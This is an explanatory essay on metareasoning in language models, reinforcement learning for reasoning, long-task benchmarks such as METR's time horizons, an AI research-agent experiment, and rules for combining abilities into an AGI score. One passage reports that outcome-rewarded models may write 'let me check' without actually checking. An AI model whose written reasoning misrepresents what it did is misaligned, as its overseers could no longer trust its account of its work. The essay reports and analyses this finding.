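Russell and Wefald consider a computation worth doing when the expected gain from a better decision outweighs the resources the computation uses. The difference is the value of computation. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that these resources are usually time or energy.

Suppose a program scores 100 points for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and loses 5 points for each check it runs. Its current answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right, so its expected score is 70. One check would raise the chance to 80 per cent, a gain of 10 points and a net value of +5, so the program should run it. A second check would raise the chance only to 82 per cent, a gain of 2 points and a net value of −3, so the program should stop and give its answer. *Learning to select computations* (2017) states the general rule that a program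 should stop thinking and act once no further computation has a positive value.

A program that looks only one check ahead may stop too soon. Suppose one check could never change its answer, but two together would raise its chance of being right from 70 to 90 per cent. The first check alone is worth −5, while the pair is worth 20 − 10 = +10. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) shows that the one-step rule, which Russell and Wefald had used as an approximation, tends to stop too early for this reason.

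Hay and colleagues also prove that the best policy does, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each computation. In the example, perfect information would raise the expected value from 70 to 100, so with a penalty of 5 per check, the program should average at most 30/5 = 6 checks. A particular case may take far more if the evidence keeps returning to an even balance.

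In practice, the program has to estimate beforehand how much a check will help, and making that estimate also takes computation. Game-playing programs can avoid some of this difficulty. The Go program MoGo chose which line of play to simulate next with a rule designed for gamblers choosing among slot machines. Hay and colleagues point out that a gambler loses money on every bad pull, whereas simulating a bad move uses only computing time. The rule therefore steers the program away from unpromising moves too strongly, and it provides no way to decide when to stop simulating.

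### Why text predictors seemed unable to correct themselves

In the GPT-3 period, some sceptics thought that a text predictor could never manage its own reasoning in this way. People often try out an argument in their heads and discard it when they notice that it makes no sense. GPT-3 produced one token at a time, and every token became part of the text it had to continue. By the time a bad argument was recognisable, it was already in that text, and the most likely continuation of a bad argument is more of the same. These sceptics expected that a separate program built around the model would have to catch the bad arguments.

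The network's structure added to the problem. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits how many successive steps it can perform before producing an output. It can't complete a calculation that needs more steps within a single token, however well it has learned the method.

Self-correction matters a great deal for long tasks because small error rates compound. If a model makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps, and any unrepaired mistake ruins the task, it will complete a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time when it repairs no mistakes and 90 per cent of the time when it repairs nine in ten.

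### How models learned to check their work

Writing out intermediate steps removed the limit on how many steps a model could take in succession. A model asked for 17 × 24 can write that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the sum is 408. Each result becomes input for the next step, so the amount of computation grows with the length of the text. In 2022 researchers showed that large models solved many more problems when the prompt encouraged them to write such steps. But the models still seldom went back to fix errors.

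Reinforcement learning made them do so more often. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the technique is central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 partly because a computer can check results in mathematics and programming. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the standard reward, which is 1 if an attempt's final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise.

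In a common form of this training, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training program compares their rewards. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. The right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If attempts that recheck a doubtful calculation succeed more often, rechecking becomes more common without anyone having to mark it as a good step.

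Attempts vary in length, so the model also learns when to finish. Developers usually let customers choose a level of reasoning effort, so people do part of the metareasoning. For very long tasks, the harness can summarize earlier reasoning, and the model continues from the summary.

Although the sceptics were right that a model can't delete a token it has produced, it can write that an earlier step was wrong and continue from a corrected version. Training can make it likely to do this. Written language also helped with organising thoughts of many different kinds, the difficulty Russell had raised about Lee Sedol's thinking. The same chain of text can hold a calculation, a new subgoal or a reason to reject a class of approaches.

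However, a model's written reasoning isn't a dependable record of how it reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding right answers doesn't by itself ensure that the written reasoning produced them. A model may therefore write "let me check" without doing a useful check.

### What the training changes

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) investigated which of a model's choices reinforcement learning improves. It compared a small pretrained model with 4 billion parameters to a copy trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Each model made 16 attempts at each of 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students.

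At every token, a program compared the two models' top choices. They differed at about 4 per cent of positions, and there the program used the trained model's choice. The original model wrote everything else. The table shows the results of this and some simpler changes.

| Who wrote the answer | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model alone | 10.0 |
| Original model, with "Alright" as its first word | 13.2 |
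| Original model, with "Alright" first and its own top choice wherever the two differed | 14.7 |
| Original model, with the trained model's choice wherever the two differed | 18.4 |
| Trained model alone | 19.3 |

Taking 4 per cent of the tokens from the trained model and the rest from the original recovered about 90 per cent of the improvement. A token from the trained model can change all the text that follows, and the mixed answers were nearly twice as long as the original model's. In one problem, the original model missed an overlap between two families of solutions, while the trained model and the mixture both checked for it.

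The first word matters partly because it starts a more deliberate style of answer. The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the original. But when Zhang and colleagues inserted such words by fixed rules, they didn't get the same benefit that the trained model's later choices gave. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from changing course at the right places, which is close to what Russell and Wefald meant by choosing computations well.

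Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a new ability. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which pretrained models match their further-trained versions when both get enough attempts, which suggests that the further training mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Other studies they cite found that pretrained models already backtrack and check their work, and that reasoning models mostly learn when to do so. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that training on small, solvable steps lets a model build long solutions that were absent before.

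Part of this disagreement is about what "could already find" means. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each right 60 per cent of the time, it completes all ten about once in 165 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95 per cent, it completes all ten in 60 per cent of attempts. A customer who asks once would call the ability new, even though the model could occasionally find the solution before that training.

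The training also made the model's attempts less varied, which leaves it fewer alternatives when its usual approach fails. The trained model started its 16 answers to a problem in about 3 different ways on average, while the original used almost 16. With 256 attempts at each problem, the mixture solved 67.5 per cent of the problems at least once, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model. These experiments used small models, so the exact proportions may not apply to leading ones.

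### Too much thinking and too little

*MetaCtrl* (2026) describes two common faults of reasoning models in Russell and Wefald's terms. A model overthinks if it continues after more computation has stopped being worthwhile, and underthinks if it stops while more would still be worthwhile. *SteadyThought* (2026) uses "under-thinking" for a slightly different fault, in which a model keeps switching direction before it has developed a promising idea. Such a model can write at length without thinking enough about any one approach.

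Ordinary tests present one question at a time, so they reveal little about how well a model divides its effort between questions, as a person sitting an exam must. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions with a single limit on total reasoning tokens. The models saw every question and its point value at the start, and could skip questions or answer them in any order.

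The models mostly worked through the questions in order and used fewer tokens on later ones. On the 20-question exams, the number of tokens a question received had a correlation of −0.48 with its position and 0.11 with its point value. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one.) Harder questions got more tokens on short exams, but this effect weakened as the exams grew longer and the token budget tighter. Fan and colleagues infer that the models kept working on hard questions once they had started them, rather than setting aside effort for them in advance.

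The five smaller models did substantial work on 80 per cent of the questions in the shortest exams and 40 per cent in the longest. Preview versions of DeepSeek's V4 models, the most advanced in the study, reached only 23 and 29 per cent of the questions in the longest exams. When the researchers told models to plan how to use the budget, the models spread it more evenly but still didn't favour valuable questions.

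A model can learn to do better. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) first trained models to predict how much reasoning a problem would take and whether it was worth attempting, then used reinforcement learning on sets of problems with a shared limit. In the most favourable result, scores were 417 per cent higher than those of the best comparable method. This suggests that the poor exam technique comes at least partly from training on separate problems and isn't a fixed limit of language models. Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, and tests in this area are scarce. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, lists knowledge and control of one's own thinking among the abilities that existing tests cover poorly.

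### Hard puzzles and long tasks

Progress on single problems has been very fast. In March 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of rule-finding puzzles like those that began the series in 2019. The new puzzles often combine several rules or use a rule that changes with context, so a solver's first idea is usually wrong or incomplete. People who took the test solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles they tried. Language models without reasoning scored zero when the test was released, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 3 per cent that spring. The best score then rose to 16 per cent in July (Grok 4), 54 per cent in December (GPT-5.2 Pro) and 85 per cent in February 2026 (an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think).

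This is good evidence that models can now test and discard ideas while working on a problem. Some of the rise may come from ARC material in the training data. The test also doesn't require a model to choose which puzzles to spend effort on.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures how well agents handle longer tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent should succeed with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for two hours.

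According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task, timed people on the tasks, and fitted a curve relating success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve has the form

*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>),

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. If *h* is eight hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of the time on 32-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore two hours, a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon. Someone who wants to delegate work without checking it would care more about the 80 per cent figure, or a stricter one.

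*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put o3's 50 per cent horizon at about 110 minutes and found that the leading models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. With a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. The doubling time since 2024 had fallen to about three months. The 2025 paper attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, a skill the sceptics had thought a text predictor couldn't have, along with better reasoning and tool use.

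In spring 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The suite had too few long tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, many different curves fit the results almost equally well, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can move the estimate by many hours.

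The scale is also based on the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without this assumption and found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid early growth may reflect how little difficulty rises in that range.

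METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, published in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

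Data from OpenAI suggest the same. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's trend with OpenAI's figures for real research tasks inside the company. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts implied. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to score them. OpenAI had also reported in September that more than half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention, so "success" in that report includes a good deal of work that a person partly directed.

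### Running a research project

The clearest evidence about long-term planning comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not the papers themselves. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble its training data. The agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and extra credits for running experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

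The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only for things like a harness bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, because the experiments were poorly motivated and the conclusions went beyond the evidence.

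Many of the failures were failures of metareasoning. The agent studying personas planned to spend about 42 hours exploring methods, but after quick positive results from the first, it dropped the others and stopped exploring after five hours. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small tests that couldn't have been conclusive, and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Both also left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, even though their own reviews still rated the papers below the standard for acceptance.

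This is a clear mistake by Russell and Wefald's rule. The unspent money had no other use, and the instructions encouraged the agents to spend it, so they had very little to lose by thinking more. More thinking could have helped a lot because the papers were still inadequate.

The agents also handled criticism badly. They could get reviews from other AI systems, and these reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the reviews listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They narrowed their claims and added caveats when they needed to reconsider the data or the method. This resembles Martin's hypothetical AI that has all the knowledge it needs but spends its time on a detail.

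Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had their own ideas about how to answer the question and knew that an AI had written the work. Stronger models have appeared since, though the November results suggest that poor judgement has persisted through at least some model upgrades. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's review of Anthropic describes AI there mainly as an assistant to researchers.

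### Scaling or a new method

Pretraining apparently supplied many parts of this ability, since pretrained models can sometimes backtrack and check their work. But the skill at issue is deciding when to do so, and models learned that through reinforcement learning, not from more pretraining alone.

People who call this scaling point out that reinforcement learning is decades old, that the networks are still transformers predicting tokens, and that rewarding a final answer with a 1 or 0 is a simple idea. They are right on the broader reading of scaling, because developers got much of the improvement by using far more of this training and more run-time computation.

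People who call reasoning models a new method point out that making GPT-3's design bigger never produced a dependable reasoner. Researchers had to find a way to train on long chains of thought and collect enough problems with checkable answers. The slow scenario for AGI reflects this view by ranking reasoning models with the transformer as a breakthrough. By that standard, Martin was right that managing mental activity would need its own breakthrough, which OpenAI announced in September 2024, less than four years after he wrote.

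The classification affects what people expect next. If more of the same training is enough, models should learn to run research projects the way they learned to solve competition problems. If the method works only where a program can check the answer, models may need another invention to learn judgement about open-ended work. The evidence so far favours a middle position. Scaling in the broader sense has taught models to control their thinking well on problems with checkable answers, and some of that skill carries over to long software tasks. Little of it yet extends to deciding which question to pursue or when to abandon a plan.

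Good AI reviewers might offer a way to extend the training, because a program that could reliably judge research could also reward it. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, all the reviewers except one lenient tool consistently found the agents' two papers inadequate. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one.

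## Combining the milestones into a measure of AGI

Deciding whether a system is AGI takes a list of abilities, a threshold for each, and a rule for combining the results. Russell's list implies that AGI requires every milestone, so a system that lacks even one isn't AGI, however good it is at the rest. Other researchers add up points, which lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another.

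### Ten domains and a score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. They score each system from 0 to 100 per cent by adding up points across a list of abilities. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests for people. Psychologists developed the theory over about a century using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together tests on which the same people tend to do well.

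The list has ten domains, each worth ten points. The table shows an example task from each domain and the points Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
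| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities under several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a draft novel from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
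| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 missed three reasoning points. Two were for induction, or working out a rule from examples, and the third was for sorting cards by an unstated rule with only simple feedback on each choice. It earned its three speed points for reading, writing and simple sums. It scored nothing on the other seven speed tests, such as reaction time, partly because it was slow with images and sound.

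Neither model got any points for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant bottleneck, because a model without lasting memory has to relearn the context in every interaction. In October 2025, they thought a full score was unlikely within a year.

These scores are imprecise because the tests describe tasks and give a few examples rather than a fixed set of questions, so two people could grade the same model differently. The paper gives no scores for people. A full score represents someone who has mastered every domain, which is more than a college degree requires, so an ordinary graduate would presumably score below 100. Without knowing how far below, we can't say how far 57 is from a typical adult's score.

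### Strengths that hide weaknesses

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that very long context windows can hide a model's lack of lasting memory, just as search engines can hide its unreliable recall. A programmer can paste an entire codebase into the window and get answers that seem to draw on lasting memory of the project. But this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be an adapter that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the model gains experience.

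The paper is right that these workarounds break down on long tasks, as the experiments on cumulative learning also showed. But they may still deserve some credit, because an assistant that keeps notes could pass some of the paper's own tests of memory storage, such as repeating a grocery list it was given earlier. The score for this domain therefore depends on whether the notes count as part of the system.

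### Averages and weakest links

Weighting ten domains equally and adding them up gives the arithmetic mean of their percentage scores. A system that scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in memory storage has a mean of 90, which seems close to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it, and they advise publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

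Other rules give very different results for this system. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result 0. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, is pulled down even more by low scores. The strictest rule uses the lowest score. The table shows the result of each rule for a system that scores 100 in nine domains, as its score in the tenth rises.

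| Score in the tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 63 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 | 10 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 91 | 50 |

A complete failure barely lowers the arithmetic mean, but the geometric mean is too sensitive to small differences near zero. It jumps from 0 to 63 when the weak score rises from 0 to 1, a difference that could easily be measurement error.

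Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing a single rule. He uses a formula that includes all of them:

*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>)/*n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub> are the domain scores, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean when *p* is −1, and approaches the lowest score as *p* falls further. Fourati averages *M*<sub>*p*</sub> over values of *p* from −1 to 1, which is the area under the curve divided by the width of the range. GPT-4 gets 7 and GPT-5 gets 24, though he starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5 instead of 57. With his settings, the system with nine perfect scores and one zero would get about 38.

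These results depend partly on an arbitrary choice. Zeros make the formula break down when *p* is 0 or negative, so Fourati replaces them with a tiny positive number. Without this replacement, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 0 instead of 16. If the number were a hundred times smaller, the mean would be about 10.

Fourati also calculates the effect of raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30 with its other scores unchanged. The arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55. A developer trying to raise the geometric mean would therefore work on the weakest ability first, while one trying to raise the arithmetic mean would work on whichever ability was easiest to improve.

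Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5 scored about 10 to 18 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, depending on the version, which is closer to his 24 than to 58. This is probably a coincidence, because the puzzles don't test memory from one day to the next, and models have since done far better on them without solving the memory problem.

The best rule for combining the milestones depends on how the system will be used. A system that has to work alone for months will probably fail wherever its weakest ability matters, because nobody is there to make up for it. If people work with the system and supply what it lacks, its average score is a better guide to its value. Martin's claim about transformation concerned systems that people work with in this way, so a low score on a strict measure doesn't refute it.

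### Abilities that support one another

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that equal weights ignore how abilities depend on one another. Lasting memory lets a system build up knowledge and skills, while speed only makes it faster at what it can already do. Reynolds would therefore give more weight to the abilities that others rely on. His provisional weights give reasoning 14 points out of 100 and speed 6, based on human test results and assumptions about which abilities support others.

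But Reynolds gives memory storage only 7 points, fewer than under equal weights, even though its absence is his main example of what equal weights hide. His weights raise GPT-5's score from 57 to about 64. Changing the weights can't solve the problem, because in a weighted average a zero in one domain can lower the total by no more than that domain's weight. A rule such as the geometric mean is needed to make one failure affect the whole result.

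Reynolds's other objection, that a single test can't show whether an ability lasts, is stronger. He thinks of general intelligence as a set of abilities and the mechanisms that keep them working under stress, much as shared ancestry and reproduction keep the traits of a species together. To measure one part of this, he would teach a system new material, test it immediately, and test it again after one, three and seven days in fresh sessions without tools. The system's result is the average share of its first score that it keeps in the later tests. A system that scored 80 at first and then 60, 40 and 20 would have kept 75, 50 and 25 per cent, for an average of 50 per cent.

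Reynolds would also test systems while degrading or removing their tools. If a score falls from 80 to 65 without the search engine, the tool was adding to an ability the system already had, but if it falls to 20, the tool was replacing a missing ability. These figures are invented, and Reynolds hasn't tested any models. His memory test is also hard on current systems, because a model with frozen weights would keep almost nothing in a fresh session without tools, even if its notes worked well in practice. The test would measure whether the model learns, but not how useful the whole product is.

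Burnell and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of tools in their March 2026 framework. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the people in the comparison the same tools. They accept that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, and that some tests would no longer measure what they are meant to. For example, a history test no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet.

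### Profiles without a total

Burnell and colleagues also divide intelligence into ten parts, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

Under this proposal, AI systems and a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school would take the same private tests for each faculty. A system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of people it beat, and the scores would not be added together. A system below the human median in any faculty would have a significant weakness. One above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations, and one in the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone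 in the sample.

This method supplies the human comparison that Hendrycks and colleagues lack, but its standard is higher than it first appears. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The real proportion must be larger, because people who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others, but it is probably still a minority. A system could therefore fall short of this level and still have a more even profile than most adults. So far the framework includes profiles only of imaginary systems, because good private tests don't yet exist for several faculties.

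### Aguirre's three routes to human level

*At the threshold*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, lists 15 abilities in which the AI systems of mid-2024 were below the level of human experts. For each ability, Aguirre estimates the percentage chances that AI will reach human level by scaling current techniques, by combining them with other known techniques, or by developing new ones. His estimates for planning, for example, are 10/85/5. The estimates have no dates attached and don't measure how close AI has come. The three numbers add up to 100 for every ability except reasoning, where 95/5/5 adds up to 105, so they leave no chance that AI never reaches human level.

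Aguirre revised the reasoning row after reasoning models appeared, and he regards that ability as essentially solved. The 95 per cent for scaling shows how much the first number depends on when it was written, because training on long chains of thought began as a new method and then became a current technique that developers could scale.

Aguirre considers new techniques the most likely route only for sentience, the capacity to have experiences, and he doesn't think AI needs sentience to advance AI research. He concludes that scaling existing or known techniques will probably take AI beyond human intelligence in most respects. These are one person's guesses, though, and he warns that the abilities aren't independent, so an unexpected obstacle to one could delay several.

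### Russell's list beside the newer ones

The table matches Russell's four milestones and Martin's two additions with the closest entries on the newer lists. The match is rough, since several entries belong in more than one row.

| Milestone | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Aguirre (scaling/known/new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using known facts | Knowledge, memory retrieval, deduction | Memory, reasoning | Truth-grounding 30/65/5, reasoning 95/5/5 |
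| Perception | Visual and auditory processing | Perception | Multi-sense processing 30/60/10 |
| Language | Reading and writing | Parts of perception and generation | No separate entry |
| Cumulative learning | Memory storage, induction | Learning, memory | Learning and memory 5/80/15, abstraction 30/50/20 |
| Discovering actions | Planning, in part | Planning, learning skills by practice | Planning 10/85/5, agency 5/90/5 |
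| Managing mental activity | No separate entry | Metacognition, attention, executive functions | Self-awareness 20/55/25 |

Discovering actions, the milestone Russell considered most important, hardly affects the score that Hendrycks and colleagues calculate. Planning is worth one point in 100, and they don't test whether a system can invent useful high-level actions. Managing mental activity has no domain of its own. Their definition of reasoning mentions the flexible control of attention, but they test reasoning with short puzzles, which can't show whether a system knows when to abandon a week-old plan. A system could in principle score close to 100 and still lack two of Russell's four abilities.

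Burnell and colleagues cover both milestones better. Their definition of metacognition includes estimating the chance that an answer is right, noticing errors, and moving on from material one already knows well, which is close to Russell's idea of stopping when further thought isn't worth the effort. Their definition of learning includes forming new concepts, the half of cumulative learning that simple memory tests don't measure.

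The newer lists add abilities that Russell didn't mention, such as understanding other people's beliefs, recognising rhythm and reacting quickly. Russell listed what machines still lacked in 2019, while Hendrycks and colleagues tried to list everything that a definition of AGI should include. A system that reached all of Russell's milestones would have the abilities he thought AGI needed, but it might still fail for some other reason.

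Aguirre's estimate of 80 per cent for achieving learning and memory through known techniques looks reasonable if written notes count. It looks too high for cumulative learning in Russell's full sense, because changing a large model's weights every day without damaging them still seems to need a new method.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

Since at least 2023, when Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made the case, people have claimed that AGI already exists. Around the start of 2026, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, called Claude Opus 4.5 basically AGI, or at least said that it met OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ajeya Cotra disagreed in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), an essay for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She pointed out that Opus 4.5 couldn't run a profitable vending machine, and that AI agents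 were still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory.

Test results alone can't settle whether a system meets OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark consists of realistic tasks from many US jobs. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release and Claude Opus 4.6 probably does better, yet AI's economic effects remain muted. These models come close to meeting the definition if it means doing selected tasks as well as an expert, but not if it means doing most paid work autonomously.

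Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several kinds of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under the ten-domain definition, Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, and François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. Economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour.

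Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, some of which is now out of date. For Chollet's definition he cited a best competition score of 24 per cent on ARC-AGI puzzles. GPT-6 Astra has since come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features, though Chollet's foundation didn't claim that this made it AGI. This is reasonable, since passing a test can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient, but it also means that no score on ARC-AGI-3 could have proved that a model was AGI.

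The systems of 2026 aren't AGI under a definition that requires every milestone, because they haven't reached cumulative learning, but the best of them plausibly are if the definition requires only strong results across many kinds of task. More test results won't resolve this disagreement. Some people also have a financial reason to prefer one definition to another. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They reject this test because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Aguilera Briones would require anyone who proposes a definition for public use to disclose what they stand to gain from it.

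In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose dropping the term AGI. They argue that human intelligence isn't general, because evolution specialised people for survival. Magnus Carlsen, for example, seems brilliant at chess only compared with other humans, and ordinary computers easily beat him. They would instead aim for systems that can quickly learn to exceed humans at any important task. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that the brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that, with limited time and memory, the brain can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

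Much of this argument is about the word "general", and people can still compare machines with well-educated adults. The emphasis on learning is useful, though, because most tests score what a system can already do, which doesn't show how quickly it could learn a job that nobody had trained it for.

### Cotra's clearer milestones

Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI, which she thinks people keep watering down. Her main alternative is a self-sufficient AI population. If every human suddenly died, it could keep its power stations and chip factories running, build robots to repair them, and keep copying itself indefinitely. She thinks such a population might exist within five years of January 2026, and more likely than not will within ten.

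This standard doesn't require choosing weights or a type of average, because an AI population that lacked any necessary ability would eventually stop working. But it measures deployment as well as ability. If AI could run a power station but people still did so, the AI population might not survive if those people suddenly died. Cotra considers this an advantage, because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to. Someone who expects much slower adoption would disagree with her about the future rather than about what a word means.

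In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she divides the path into three stages and applies each to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips and electricity. AI reaches adequacy in a field when it can make some progress without people. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would speed up progress.

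Suppose a company makes 100 units of research progress a year with people and AI together. If it would make none without people, its AI isn't adequate, however much the AI helps. If it would make 5, the AI has reached adequacy. If the company would make 40 units without people but only 30 without AI, the AI has reached parity. If the company would make 105 units without people, the AI has reached supremacy. The losses from removing people and from removing AI needn't add up to 100, because each makes the other more productive. Modern farming depends on tractors, for example, but tractors would produce nothing without people.

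Cotra expected AI to reach adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later, and supremacy within another year after that. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) says that a shorter-term forecast she made in January, for the length of software tasks AI could complete, looked too conservative by early March.

Cotra's stages have precise definitions but may be hard to observe. No company would hand its research over to AI that could barely make progress alone, so AI could reach adequacy without anyone finding out. She thinks today's agents would probably get stuck within weeks if left to do the research themselves, but she wouldn't be very surprised to learn that they had already reached adequacy.

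## The effects so far of systems that lack some milestones

By late 2026, AI systems had produced computer-checked work on hard mathematical problems and found hundreds of security flaws in widely used software. Yet nine in ten executives in a large survey said AI had not changed their firms' productivity. This is partly because a system that lacks some abilities leaves part of each job to people, whose speed limits the total effect.

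### Why one slow step matters

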